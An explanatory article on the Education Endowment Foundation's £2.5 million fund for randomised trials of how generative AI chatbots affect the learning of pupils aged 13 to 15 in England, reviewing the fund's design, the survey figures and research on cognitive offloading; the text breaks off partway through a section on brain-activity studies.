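# The Education Endowment Foundation's £2.5 million fund for research on AI and pupils' learning

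## The fund and the body behind it

In June 2026 the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), an independent charity that funds and publishes trials of teaching methods in England, offered research teams up to £2.5 million to study how generative AI affects pupils' learning. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, that produces text and other material on request. Pupils can use it to explain a hard idea, plan an essay or do their homework for them. The EEF wants to know how such help affects pupils' own knowledge and thinking. In the press release that opened the fund, *New landmark programme of research to investigate the impact of Generative AI*, it described an "urgent evidence gap".

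The programme centres on cognitive offloading, which here means handing a mental task such as recalling, planning or reasoning to an AI tool. The EEF leaves open whether offloading helps pupils learn more deeply or makes them less engaged, too reliant on the tool and quicker to forget. Its chief executive, Becky Francis, also worried about "widening inequalities" between groups of learners, Kenney reported in the trade newspaper Schools Week (*£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*).

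The fund has since moved quickly by the standards of education research. The EEF opened its call for bids, *The impact of Generative AI (GenAI) on learning and cognition* (2026), on 8 June. Teams had until 18 June to ask questions and until 30 June to submit an outline proposal. On 27 November the EEF announced three randomised trials and invited state secondary schools in England to sign up. The researchers plan to work in those schools in the spring and summer of 2027, and the EEF expects the first findings that year.

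### A charity with government money

The Sutton Trust, a foundation concerned with social mobility, set up the EEF in 2011 in partnership with another charity, Impetus. The government's Department for Education (DfE), which is responsible for schools in England, provided £125 million. The Sutton Trust described this at the time as a "one-off, arms-length grant".

The EEF had to spend its founding grant within 15 years, so without new money it might have been winding down in 2026, the year it opened the AI fund. In 2022 ministers gave it a further £137 million, which they announced in the Department for Education's *£200 million of funding announced to address the disadvantage gap*. That grant keeps the charity going until at least 2032. Spread evenly over ten years, it comes to £13.7 million a year, before investment returns or money from partners. Spending the full £2.5 million on the AI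 fund would use a little under a fifth of one year's share. The EEF expects to spend up to that amount across several studies, so the final bill may be lower.

The EEF is a charity funded by a government grant, but the form of the grant gives it some independence. The grant is an endowment, a lump sum that the EEF holds, invests and spends over many years. The EEF therefore does not have to ask a minister for a new budget each year, and a finding that embarrasses the government does not put the next year's budget at risk. This protection is limited, because the EEF's long-term future has already depended once on a government's decision to renew the endowment, and may do so again in the early 2030s.

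The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) is a charity that aims to break the link between family income and educational achievement. According to its *Who we are, and what we do*, children from low-income families are less likely than others to reach the expected levels of language and physical development when they start school, and the gaps then widen. The EEF summarises existing research for teachers, funds new trials, and helps schools, nurseries and colleges act on the results. Because of its aim, nearly everything it publishes about the AI fund mentions disadvantaged pupils, meaning those from low-income families. Researchers in England usually identify these pupils by their eligibility for free school meals.

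Few organisations have run as many experiments in schools as the EEF. It commissioned more than 160 randomised trials in its first ten years, according to *The Education Endowment Foundation* (2024), a chapter from Cambridge University Press. By March 2025 the total had passed 200, with more than 14,000 schools, nurseries and colleges taking part. These later figures come from the Education Endowment Foundation's *Invitation to Tender* (2025) for a printer, which also reports that 70% of school leaders say they use EEF evidence in their decisions.

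Kenney's article calls the EEF the government's "go-to education research body". This is a journalist's phrase with no legal weight, but the EEF does have official roles. It is the official What Works Centre for Education, according to Impetus' *Education Endowment Foundation*. What Works is a network of independent organisations that gather evidence for central and local government and people who work in public services. It took part of its approach from the institute that advises the health service on which treatments are effective. In its 2022 White Paper on schools, the government also gave the EEF ongoing responsibility for regularly reviewing the frameworks for teachers' professional development and advising other national bodies, including the new curriculum body, on evidence, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF responds to new White Paper from the Department for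 Education*.

The call for bids limits the research to learners and schools in England. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own school systems. Describing the findings as results for "UK pupils" would overstate what the trials cover.

### The figure behind the urgency

In both its June and November announcements, the EEF supports the case for research by stating that 66.5% of teenagers aged 13 to 18 use AI to help with literacy and learning. The figure comes from *Young people's use of generative AI to support literacy in 2025* (Picton, Clark and Bonafede, 2025), a report for the National Literacy Trust, a charity that surveys children about reading and writing every year.

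The survey's question was broader than the EEF's wording suggests. The Trust asked young people whether they had heard of generative AI, with examples including ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Snapchat's My AI, and whether they had used it. Of those who had heard of it, 66.5% said they had used it. That figure includes any use, whether once or often, and whether for schoolwork or something else.

Picton and colleagues asked young people who used AI at least once a month what they used it for, and 60.9% named help with homework, while 52.8% named fun. Since monthly users cannot outnumber all users, at most about 39% of the young people who answered the AI questions used it regularly for homework. That is still a very large number of pupils, but well below two in three.

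Kenney's article gave the figure as "more than two-thirds", but 66.5% is just under two-thirds (66.7%). Including the 3.1% who had never heard of generative AI lowers the share to 64.4%, or 32,757 users out of the 50,848 who answered.

The sample was very large but not random. Between January and March 2025 the survey reached 63,810 people aged 13 to 18, of whom 50,848 answered the questions on AI. The Trust recruits schools through its own networks, newsletters and social media, and gives each one a report on its pupils in return, so schools that care about literacy may well be over-represented. Nine in ten of those who answered were aged 13 to 16, which suits the EEF's purposes, and 87% went to school in England.

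The figure is also out of date. The National Literacy Trust's *Annual Literacy Survey* for 2026, which closed in March, puts AI use among 13 to 18-year-olds at 79.0%, with 59.5% using it at least weekly, up from 45.6% a year earlier. The EEF was still quoting the older number in November. The Trust's results for overall use across four years were 37.1%, 77.1%, 66.5% and 79.0%. The odd dip in the third year suggests that the mix of schools, or pupils' idea of what counts as AI, shifts the result by several points. None of this weakens the case for the research, which the EEF, if anything, understated.

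The 2025 report's figures on free school meals are less well known but matter more to a charity concerned with family income. Young people who received free school meals were about as likely to have used AI as those who did not (66.7% against 67.0%), but 30.0% of them said they usually just copied what it told them for homework, against 24.0% of the others. Overall, copying rose from 20.9% in 2024 to 25.1%, and it was far more common at ages 13 to 16 (26.8%) than at 16 to 18 (10.0%).

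The survey cannot show that AI is already doing more harm to poorer pupils, because pupils who copy from a chatbot might otherwise have copied from a friend or handed in nothing. Half of the young people (50.8%) agreed that AI helped them learn when parents and teachers weren't around, but this is weak evidence that it did, because people are not reliable judges of how much they have learned.

### What a trial does, and the terms it uses

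A randomised controlled trial avoids this problem by assigning people or schools to different treatments by chance. If enough take part, the groups will have roughly the same mix of keen and reluctant pupils, richer and poorer pupils, and pupils who do and don't habitually copy, so researchers can attribute later differences to the treatment. The control group does not get the treatment being tested.

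A trial that the EEF published in October 2026 applied the method to teachers. The EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports on Aila, a lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a public body that the DfE funds. The trial involved 464 teachers in 108 schools. The researchers encouraged one group to plan with Aila and told the other not to use it. The Aila group spent an average of two and a half hours a week planning and preparing resources, about 49 minutes less than the other group's three hours and 19 minutes. The EEF also reported that use of the tool fell over the ten weeks and that teachers had mixed opinions of it, which is some evidence that the foundation will publish lukewarm findings about a government-backed product.

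Teachers in the control group were free to use other AI tools. Researchers call it contamination when members of a control group use the treatment or something like it. The 49-minute figure therefore compares Aila with whatever those teachers did instead, which may have included using ChatGPT, rather than with planning without AI.

Time is easier to measure than learning, because a pupil using a chatbot can produce excellent work and understand none of it. Pupils therefore need to take a test without AI, so that their marks reflect what they have learned and not what the tool can do. Holding the test days or weeks after they study the material also shows how much they remember.

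Marks on one test do not compare directly with marks on another, so researchers usually convert the gap between two groups into an effect size. They take the difference between the average scores and divide it by the standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread in scores. Suppose that pupils who revised with a chatbot average 52 marks on an unaided test, the control group averages 50, and the standard deviation is 10 marks. Then

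effect size = (52 − 50) / 10 = 0.2 SD.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil in the chatbot group did better than about 58% of the control group. That figure would be 50% if the chatbot had no effect. If the scores were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 20 marks, the same two-mark lead would be only 0.1 SD, and the 58% would fall to 54%. A negative effect size would mean that the chatbot users did worse.

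Two of the three trials will test a chatbot's guided mode, and one of those will also test the standard mode. In standard mode, a chatbot answers whatever the pupil asks, while in guided mode it asks questions and gives hints before supplying an answer. If a pupil types in an equation, for example, the guided mode might ask what the first step should be. Google's Gemini has such a mode, called Guided Learning.

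The trials will involve pupils in Year 9, aged 13 or 14, and Year 10, aged 14 or 15. Year 10 is usually the first of two years of study for GCSEs, the national exams that pupils in England take at about 16, at the end of Year 11. Pupils who revise science with a chatbot in Year 10 in the summer of 2027 will take most of their GCSEs without a chatbot a year later.

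## What the EEF asked researchers to do and how it chose them

The Education Endowment Foundation's call for bids limited which pupils and software researchers could study, and what would count as good evidence. Teams could choose the school subject, the length of the study and the use of AI, such as summarising a text, explaining an idea, showing a worked example or giving feedback on a draft. The EEF wanted to learn "which cognitive processes are worth protecting" from offloading and which ones AI could support. It did not expect one round of funding to settle this, but hoped for initial conclusions that teachers could begin to use.

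### Pupils aged 13 to 15

Teams had to study learners in England aged 13 to 15, either across that range or in a single year group, mainly because most existing research has used university students. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University review of research relevant to schools, also found that much of the research concerned people over 18. The review's November update (2026) added 32 causal studies, but only five of those on students took place in American schools.

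The lower limit keeps every pupil at or above 13, the UK's age of digital consent. From that age, children can agree to an online service's use of their personal data without a parent's consent. Year 9 is the first school year in which every pupil has turned 13. The age of digital consent may change, because ministers told the UK Parliament in March 2026 that they were seeking powers to raise it. If it rose to 16, the EEF's whole age range would be below it, and studies like these would become harder to set up.

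The EEF thought GCSEs would make a long study with Year 11 difficult. That is a sensible concern, but excluding Year 11 leaves out the pupils with the most revision to do. The research will also provide little evidence about primary school children, who are still learning to read and write, or about sixth-formers. Older teenagers copy from AI much less, so results from Years 9 and 10 may not hold for 17-year-olds.

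### General chatbots, but not AI tutors

The EEF asked for research on general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and discouraged teams from studying tools made for education, such as AI tutors. It wanted findings that would apply beyond a single product, and it tests educational tools in other work. In a partnership with the DfE, the EEF will invest £7 million in up to 15 randomised trials or other rigorous evaluations of promising classroom technology.

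The choice probably suits the way pupils use AI, since they can open ChatGPT for help with homework without waiting for their school to buy anything. But it excludes tools with teaching safeguards, such as tutoring chatbots that reason step by step instead of giving direct answers. Fesler and colleagues found that these tools showed more promise in early results than general-purpose ones. A poor result from the EEF's trials would therefore be weak evidence against AI tutors.

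The EEF allowed study modes because they support learning in general and not one particular course. Study modes and AI tutors are similar, since companies make both for people who are trying to learn. The practical difference is that a study mode comes with a chatbot many pupils already use.

Teams also had to comply with safety standards, which complicates testing an ordinary chatbot. Under the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of standards for products in schools and colleges, products should not give final answers or full solutions by default. They should start with hints, ask for the pupil's own attempt and show a full solution only after a genuine try. A chatbot in standard mode does not reliably do this, but researchers need that mode to compare guided help with the help pupils get when they simply ask for an answer.

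There may be a way round this, because the DfE wrote the standards mainly for companies that supply schools and allows exceptions in specific cases. One is the review of prior knowledge, which might cover a revision session. The EEF told bidders to explain how they would deal with any safety features that a chatbot lacked. It gave data privacy, security, intellectual property and safeguarding as examples, but did not mention the rule about withholding answers.

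The Department for Education already expects products to detect and report offloading, as part of an effort to prevent "cognitive deskilling", and says it may change its standards as evidence arrives. The EEF's trials could supply some of that evidence, and could also show that the rule is too strict.

### Evidence of cause and effect

Every study had to support a claim about cause and effect, which requires a credible counterfactual, an estimate of how the same pupils would have done without the AI. The EEF warned that studies which only described pupils' use of AI, or correlated it with other things, were "unlikely to be competitive". Teams could work in a laboratory or a classroom, and could randomise schools, classes or individual pupils. Although a laboratory gives researchers more control over what pupils do, the EEF encouraged classroom studies because teachers can more easily apply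 the results.

When the Education Endowment Foundation opened the fund in June, it said randomised trials were only one of the designs it would consider. It later chose three randomised trials. In such a trial, the researchers have to decide what pupils do with the AI. Pupils who use a guided mode because a researcher asked them to may behave differently from pupils who open a chatbot at home the night before homework is due. A descriptive study of what pupils type at home would record how they use AI on their own, but it could not show the effect on their learning.

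The education researcher Sandra Leaton Gray (2026), in *AI is exposing the limits of education's 'what works' obsession*, objects more broadly to the influence of trials. She argues that product evaluations may miss the most important questions, including how children develop when they no longer need to do a task themselves. Her main example is the government's £24 million EdTech Testbed, a programme the EEF is delivering with the DfE to try out classroom technology. The offloading fund is closer to her question because it concerns the thinking that pupils stop doing. But development takes years, and the EEF asked for outcomes that researchers could measure much sooner.

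### What to measure, and when

The EEF expected the main outcome to be cognitive, measurable in individual pupils and "proximal", meaning close to the task the AI helped with. For example, if pupils used a chatbot to learn how cells divide, a proximal test would cover cell division rather than all of GCSE biology. The EEF suggested measuring working memory, knowledge, understanding of key concepts or problem solving. Teams could add motivation, resilience and pupils' belief in their own abilities as secondary outcomes.

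A few weeks with a chatbot are unlikely to change a GCSE grade by a detectable amount, so a study has a better chance of finding an effect if it uses a narrow test, but that effect is less informative. The EEF pointed out that most existing studies measure outcomes close to the purpose of a particular tool, often with a test straight after a short period of use. POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, found little indication that gains from AI last or carry over consistently to other subjects and settings.

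For this reason the EEF also asked teams to study medium- and long-term effects. It suggested, for example, a short experiment followed by a check on what pupils remembered and how they went on using AI. It also suggested testing one subject first and then seeing whether pupils could apply what they had learned to an unfamiliar problem. It set no minimum period. It accepted that the later measurements could not be perfectly controlled, because pupils would carry on using chatbots at home.

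In its November announcement, the EEF mentioned delays of up to around three weeks before a test. A test at that point can detect quick forgetting but not the effects of relying on AI for a year.

At a minimum, teams had to collect data on pupils' earlier experience of AI. A chatbot may be much more useful to a pupil who has used one every day for two years than to one who hardly knows what to type, and this data lets researchers check whether the effects differ. The EEF let teams decide whether to analyse transcripts of pupils' conversations with the chatbot. That seems too lenient, because transcripts show whether a pupil asked for a hint or the whole answer, which a survey can capture only if the pupil remembers and is willing to admit it.

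Researchers also had to consider whether AI affects disadvantaged pupils differently, for instance because they have less access to it or less support when they use it. The EEF returned to this point throughout the call, but none of its scoring criteria for full proposals mentions disadvantaged pupils. The closest is a line on ethics, data protection, equity, diversity and inclusion, in a category worth 10% of the score. Assessors could still have used their judgement to give a team lower marks for a poor research question if it neglected disadvantaged pupils.

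### How the EEF scored the bids

Teams applied in two stages, starting with an expression of interest of about 2,000 words, submitted with full CVs. The EEF gave equal weight to the team's knowledge of the subject, its record with the proposed research methods and its plan for answering the question. Any legally constituted organisation could apply, including one based abroad if it knew enough about English schools, and applicants did not have to be on the EEF's panel of evaluators. But two of the three criteria rewarded past work, so a new team with an excellent idea could earn only a third of the marks for it.

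Shortlisted teams then wrote a proposal of up to about 7,000 words. It had to include a budget, a calculation of how many pupils the study needed, and a theory of change, which sets out the steps by which the AI is expected to affect learning. At both stages the EEF scored bids from 0 to 4 on each criterion. A bid got 0 if it totally failed to meet the requirement, 3 if it fully met it, and 4 if it exceeded it.

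For the full proposals, the EEF weighted the criteria as in the table below. The two bids are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Team | 35% | 4 | 2 |
| Method | 40% | 2 | 4 |
| Research governance | 10% | 3 | 3 |
| Value for money | 15% | 3 | 3 |
| **Weighted score** | | **2.95** | **3.05** |

Bid A has an outstanding team and a weak design:

(0.35 × 4) + (0.40 × 2) + (0.10 × 3) + (0.15 × 3) = 2.95.

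Bid B has a less experienced team and an outstanding design:

(0.35 × 2) + (0.40 × 4) + (0.10 × 3) + (0.15 × 3) = 3.05.

Bid B wins narrowly. If its design had scored 3 instead of 4, its total would have fallen to 2.65 and Bid A would have won. Value for money had much less influence. A team that dropped from 4 to 1 on it would lose 0.45 points, only slightly more than the 0.40 it would lose by dropping one point on method.

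The EEF did not have to decide on the scores alone. It could meet teams with strong proposals first, and its Grants Committee had to approve the projects.

### The timetable and the missing figures

The EEF planned to publish its answers to bidders' questions on 23 June, a week before the deadline for expressions of interest. On 16 July it would invite the shortlisted teams to write full proposals, due by 2 September, and on 16 September it would notify the successful teams. Set-up meetings would run from 20 September to 2 October. The Grants Committee would consider the projects in November, and work could start that month. The announcement on 27 November fits this plan.

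Shortlisted teams had almost seven weeks to write their full proposals, mostly during the school summer holidays, when teachers are hard to consult. The EEF planned to take two weeks to choose between the proposals.

The EEF's announcements do not include the number of teams that applied or the amount each project will receive, and the EEF gave bidders no indicative budget in its call. If the three trials shared the full £2.5 million equally, each would get about £833,000. If the £7 million for classroom technology paid for 15 evaluations, each would get about £467,000. These are rough upper averages, and the EEF has not said whether the three trials will use up the fund.

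The answers to bidders' questions do not appear to be available either. By November the call was no longer on the EEF's *Evidence and resources* page, so the EEF may have posted the answers and later removed them. The EEF might have used them to explain, for instance, how a trial of a standard chatbot could meet the government's safety standards.

### General findings from changing products

Each team has to produce a study plan that other researchers review and the EEF publishes. The plan should commit the team to a main outcome and a method of analysis before the results are in, so that it cannot later present whichever test came out best as the main result. The EEF will also publish a research report from each project, without naming the schools. It asked for rapid reporting, and for interim reports from projects with several stages or a long follow-up.

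The EEF had good reason to want results quickly. In the call, it acknowledged that even recent research may describe a version of ChatGPT that has since changed. Its own trials have had the same problem. Teachers in the EEF's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* trial used the chatbot in the summer term of 2024, and the EEF published the results that December, about five months after term ended. Teachers tested Aila in the autumn term of 2025, and the results came out about ten months after term ended. With similar delays, results from a trial that finished in July 2027 would appear between December 2027 and May 2028.

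New rules may also change the products. Ministers said in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) that they would make chatbots impose regular breaks on users under 18, but they had not decided how long or how frequent the breaks should be. They promised further regulations within a year of that July document, so the rules could arrive during the trials or soon afterwards. An update midway through a six-week trial would also be a problem, because pupils might not finish with the same software they started with.

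The EEF wants findings about chatbots in general, but pupils have to use some particular product, and one of the three trials will use only Gemini's Guided Learning. It is hard to see how that trial differs from the product evaluations the EEF funds elsewhere. As it announced in *Grant from Google.org to support the effective use of generative AI*, the EEF also has a $2.4 million grant from Google's charitable arm for a separate project, a tool to guide teachers on using technology and AI. There is no sign that this grant affected the choice of Gemini, but it gives readers another reason to compare the published plans with the final reports.

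The average effect of Gemini on maths scores is specific to the version pupils used, but an explanation of that effect could stay useful after the product changes. If pupils learn more in guided mode because they have to attempt each problem before they see the solution, teachers could expect a similar benefit from any chatbot that requires an attempt. They could also expect the benefit to shrink if an update let pupils get the answer by asking twice. To find such an explanation, researchers would need to record which version pupils used and what pupils and the chatbot wrote to each other. The EEF made those transcripts optional, so how widely its findings apply depends partly on whether the teams collect them.

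## How handing thinking to AI could help or harm learning

People handed mental work to objects long before there were chatbots. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, defined the habit as using physical action to change the information processing a task requires, so that it takes less mental effort. Their examples were tilting your head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone to remind you of an appointment. Socrates feared that writing would make people forgetful because they would rely on marks on a page instead of their own memory, according to *Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload Indiscriminately*, a paper on how children decide when to offload.

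### How people decide what to hand over

Risko and Gilbert explained offloading through metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. People estimate how well they would do alone and with the tool, then choose.

*A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* (Fan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps a person goes through when using AI. A pupil with an essay to write remembers how the chatbot did last time, such as whether its plan earned a good mark or it invented a quotation. The pupil compares their own ability with the chatbot's on this task and decides how much to hand over. Afterwards, they revise their opinion of their own ability and the chatbot's. They become more likely to use the chatbot again after a good result and less likely to after catching a mistake.

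Adults sensibly offload more thinking when a task is hard and when they perform badly without help, but they also act on mistaken beliefs about their own ability. They also use a tool less when they expect it to be unreliable, according to *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection*.

Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, studied these misjudgements with a memory game. Players could rely on their own memory for the full reward or use reminders for a smaller one. Suppose a player remembers 60% of the items unaided and all of them with reminders, and each item remembered unaided earns 10 points. Relying on memory then earns an average of 6 points per item, so reminders are worth using only if they give more than 6 points per item. A player who wrongly believes they remember just 40% will accept reminders that give 5 points, losing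 an average of 1 point per item. Earlier attempts to correct such errors had mixed results, but Ngai and Gilbert found that training with only five practice trials could improve people's choices.

Players of that game suffer immediately for a bad decision. A pupil who hands too much homework to a chatbot may get full marks for it and discover only in an exam months later that they don't know the material. That delay makes it much harder to learn from the mistake. One of the EEF's three trials, by a team at Leeds, is about how pupils decide what to offload to AI.

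The Education Endowment Foundation's definition is narrower than Risko and Gilbert's. It covers only mental work that learners hand to generative AI and would otherwise do themselves, so it leaves out setting reminders, writing shopping lists and asking a friend.

The EEF's definition covers only thinking that pupils "would otherwise" do. If a pupil was never going to plan an essay, letting a chatbot plan it is not offloading in this sense, and the pupil might even learn something from seeing a plan. Researchers need to know what pupils do when they have no AI. They also need to be careful in applying older research to this narrower definition, because much of that research concerned memory aids. Forgetting an appointment saved in your phone does little harm, but a pupil who hands over reasoning may miss the practice that would have taught them to reason.

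### The case for harm

The argument that AI could harm learning starts with how memory works. *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education* (Lodge and Loble, 2026), a report for an Australian network on digital education, describes two kinds of memory. Working memory holds what someone is currently thinking about, perhaps as few as four new items at once. Long-term memory holds everything they have learned and has no practical limit. People learn by using working memory to build organised knowledge in long-term memory. This knowledge lets a biology teacher think of respiration as one familiar idea, while a pupil has to keep oxygen, glucose, carbon dioxide and energy in mind separately, even though the teacher's working memory is no larger.

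Building that knowledge takes effort. Pupils tend to remember facts better if they have had to recall them, so a quiz from memory can teach more than rereading the textbook. Psychologists call this retrieval practice. Producing an answer helps in a similar way. Lodge and Loble describe a 2025 classroom study by Duplice, in which students who came up with a word from a cue remembered it better in the long term than students who reviewed it.

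The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that slow learning but make it last longer. Many difficulties are not desirable. A badly printed worksheet slows pupils down without teaching them anything, and a pupil who has never heard of respiration gains little from spending ten minutes trying to remember what it is.

A chatbot can remove the effort pupils need to learn, along with unnecessary effort. Suppose a pupil pastes in a homework question, gets a clear paragraph, changes a few words and hands it in. The pupil hasn't recalled or worked out anything, so their long-term memory has hardly changed. But the paragraph was easy to read, and people often mistake ease of reading for understanding, which Lodge and Loble call an illusion of competence. Researchers had already found that polished teaching videos led viewers to overestimate how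 much they had learned. A good mark then seems to confirm the pupil's impression that they understand the topic. When the next topic builds on this one, the pupil finds it harder than expected and has more reason to ask the chatbot.

Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, call this a cognitive debt cycle. The metaphor comes from software. Ward Cunningham used "debt" in 1992 for the later cost of releasing code before it was ready, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 students of science, technology, engineering and maths, and suggested the cycle as a possible explanation of their findings. A survey can't confirm it, because students who are already struggling may turn to AI more. They also found that more senior students and more experienced AI users were not automatically more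 careful, so pupils may not simply grow out of bad habits.

The cycle is plausible, but a pupil can break it by closing the chatbot and trying to explain the answer aloud, which quickly shows whether they understood it. Fan and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of check.

Fan and colleagues also distinguish between handing over a task and handing over control of it. A pupil who asks a chatbot to fix the commas and then rereads the result is still in control, but another might let the chatbot choose the plan, decide whether the evidence is good enough and judge the finished essay. They call handing over control metacognitive offloading and think it often harms learning. They expect it when a task seems too hard or not worth the effort, or when a learner doesn't know where to start or can't tell a good approach from a bad one. A 13-year-old starting a new topic the night before a deadline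 may meet all of these conditions.

Some experimental support for the argument predates ChatGPT. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl and colleagues, 2021) found that offloading improved people's immediate performance but weakened their later memory. In one experiment, people who knew a memory test was coming offloaded less and remembered more, but in another the warning made no difference to how much people offloaded. So the prospect of GCSEs might persuade some pupils to do more of the thinking themselves, but it would be unwise to count on it.

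### The case for benefit

The small size of working memory is also the best argument for offloading. If a pupil can hold about four new items in mind and a confusing worksheet takes up two of those places, only two are left for the science. Having AI deal with the confusing parts would free the other two.

This idea is part of the psychologist John Sweller's cognitive load theory. Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory. Lodge and Loble follow a recent version of the theory with two kinds of load. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material, and pupils have to face it to learn. Extraneous load comes from anything unnecessary, such as muddled instructions. Older versions include a third kind, germane load, which is the effort of building knowledge, and Fan and colleagues (2026) still use it. The difference matters little in a classroom, because under either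 version a teacher would want to reduce the unnecessary load and keep the effort that builds knowledge.

Lodge and Loble use the theory to separate helpful from harmful offloading. In their view, offloading helps when a learner hands over extraneous load and uses the freed attention for the material, but handing over the intrinsic work, which they also call outsourcing, harms learning. Asking a chatbot to check grammar or explain the quadratic formula in a different way would usually be helpful, unlike asking it for a finished essay or the answer to a problem.

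Their main evidence for the benefit is a 2025 study of 240 students by Hong and colleagues. Some of the students learned to give tasks such as brainstorming and grammar to AI and to concentrate on analysis and evaluation themselves. These students' critical thinking improved more than that of the comparison groups. But this was a quasi-experiment, in which the researchers did not assign individual students to groups purely by chance, so the groups may have differed from the start. The students who used AI this way were also explicitly taught what to hand over and what to keep, and this teaching may have contributed as much to their improvement as the AI did.

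The same task can be safe or harmful to hand to AI, depending on what the pupil is supposed to be learning. Spelling, for example, is a side task in a history essay but the purpose of a spelling test. Lodge and Loble list brainstorming counter-arguments to an essay's thesis as a helpful use of AI, but they also include generating ideas in the work that a student skips by outsourcing an essay. A teacher could reasonably think that finding the counter-arguments was the most valuable part of the exercise.

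The pupil's aim matters too. Lodge and Loble contrast learners who want to understand an idea with learners who want to finish a task, and the same person may be either at different times. They cite an analysis of 1,445 AI-assisted writing sessions, in which work improved among people who edited the AI's text and got worse among those who simply accepted it. This fits their argument, though better writers may also be more inclined to edit.

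Handing the right tasks to AI can free pupils' attention, but they may not use it to learn. A pupil who no longer has to worry about spelling may think harder about respiration, or may just finish sooner. Fan and colleagues (2026) suggest that learners decide in advance how they will use the freed attention, such as by looking for a counter-example. This is good advice, but few 14-year-olds will follow it without a teacher's help.

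Lodge and Loble expect unstructured use of AI to widen existing gaps, because students who already know a lot and manage their own learning well can use it to learn faster, while students who lack those advantages are more likely to hand over the work they most need to do. This could increase the inequality that the EEF exists to reduce. However, poor study skills and low family income are different things, so a trial that compared pupils only by their eligibility for free school meals might miss a large difference between confident and struggling learners within each group.

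### A biology question, step by step

Suppose a Year 9 pupil has to explain why people breathe faster when they run. A good answer would say that working muscles need more energy, which their cells release through respiration. Respiration uses oxygen and produces carbon dioxide, so a runner breathes faster to take in more oxygen and get rid of more carbon dioxide.

To write this unaided, the pupil must recall the facts, plan an order for them, explain how each leads to the next, and check the result. A chatbot could do any of these things. The table shows what the pupil would probably lose by handing over each step, for two learning goals. These are predictions from the theory, not measurements, and a biology teacher might disagree with some of them.

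| Step handed to AI | Cost if the goal is to learn about respiration | Cost if the goal is to learn to write explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: listing the facts | High, because the pupil gets no retrieval practice | Low, because the pupil can build an explanation from facts supplied |
| Plan: putting the facts in order | Medium, because the links between facts are part of the knowledge | High, because ordering an argument is part of the skill |
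| Explain: writing the answer | High, because the pupil does not discover which links they cannot make | High, because the pupil does not practise writing |
| Check: finding mistakes | Low after a real attempt, if the pupil then corrects them | Medium, because writers need to learn to judge their own work |
| Side task: correcting spelling | Low | Low, unless scientific vocabulary is part of the goal |

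The timing of the help also matters. Many pupils confuse respiration, which happens inside cells, with breathing. If such a pupil tries a question about respiration first, they might write that it is the movement of air in and out of the lungs. A chatbot can then point out the mistake, and the pupil can correct their misunderstanding. If the pupil asks for a full answer at the start, the chatbot will probably get the science right, but the pupil may still have the misunderstanding when they sit the exam.

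A pupil who remembers nothing about respiration has nothing to retrieve, so reading the chatbot's explanation, closing it and then attempting the question would be a sensible way to start. This might not count as offloading under the EEF's definition, because the pupil could not have recalled the material alone.

A chatbot's guided mode is meant to leave more of these steps with the pupil. Its success depends partly on how easily the pupil can avoid them, and a pupil at home can always open another chatbot. Lodge and Loble describe a study in which prompts for students to manage their own learning failed because the students kept relying on the AI. In the studies where such prompts worked, the designers had built them into the task so that students could not skip them.

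### How people think and work with AI

Three well-known experiments studied what people do while using AI, and are the closest thing to direct evidence for the process described above. The participants were adults, nearly all university students, and they used versions of ChatGPT that are now several generations old. Newer models write better, which could make it more tempting to hand over a whole task, but they may also explain things better. Results from 2023 or 2024 cannot show which effect is stronger, especially for 13-year-olds.

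Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, asked 91 university students to research whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are a good idea and to justify a recommendation. The researchers randomly assigned each student to use ChatGPT 3.5 or Google. The task lasted about 20 minutes, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. The ChatGPT users experienced significantly lower cognitive load, but their inquiry had less depth. The result shows that less effort can go with weaker reasoning, but the researchers judged the students' recommendations, not how much they remembered later.

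A much larger set of experiments supports the comparison with Google. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. Those who learned from AI summaries tended to develop shallower knowledge than those who used a search engine, even when the core facts were the same. In *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, Shiri Melumad, one of the researchers, suggests that this is a result of learning that feels effortless. People using a search engine have to find sources and combine them themselves, while a chatbot gives them information that is already combined. Part of the evidence is participants' own reports about their knowledge, which are a weaker measure than a test.

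#### Brain activity and essay writing

The most famous of these experiments is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited adults from five Boston-area universities and reported results for 54 of them, with an average age of about 23. Each person wrote three essays over four months, with 20 minutes for each. One group of 18 could use only ChatGPT (GPT-4o), a second could use websites but no AI, and a third had no help. Participants wore headsets with 32 electrodes that recorded electrical activity at the scalp. The researchers used these recordings to estimate connectivity, a statistical measure of how strongly activity in one place is linked to activity in another.

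Brain connectivity was strongest in people who wrote without help, weaker in those using search engines and weakest in those using ChatGPT. Kosmyna and colleagues called this a sign of "cognitive debt". They also asked everyone to quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished. After the first essay, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users struggled to quote anything and none of them quoted correctly, while two people in each of the other groups had trouble.

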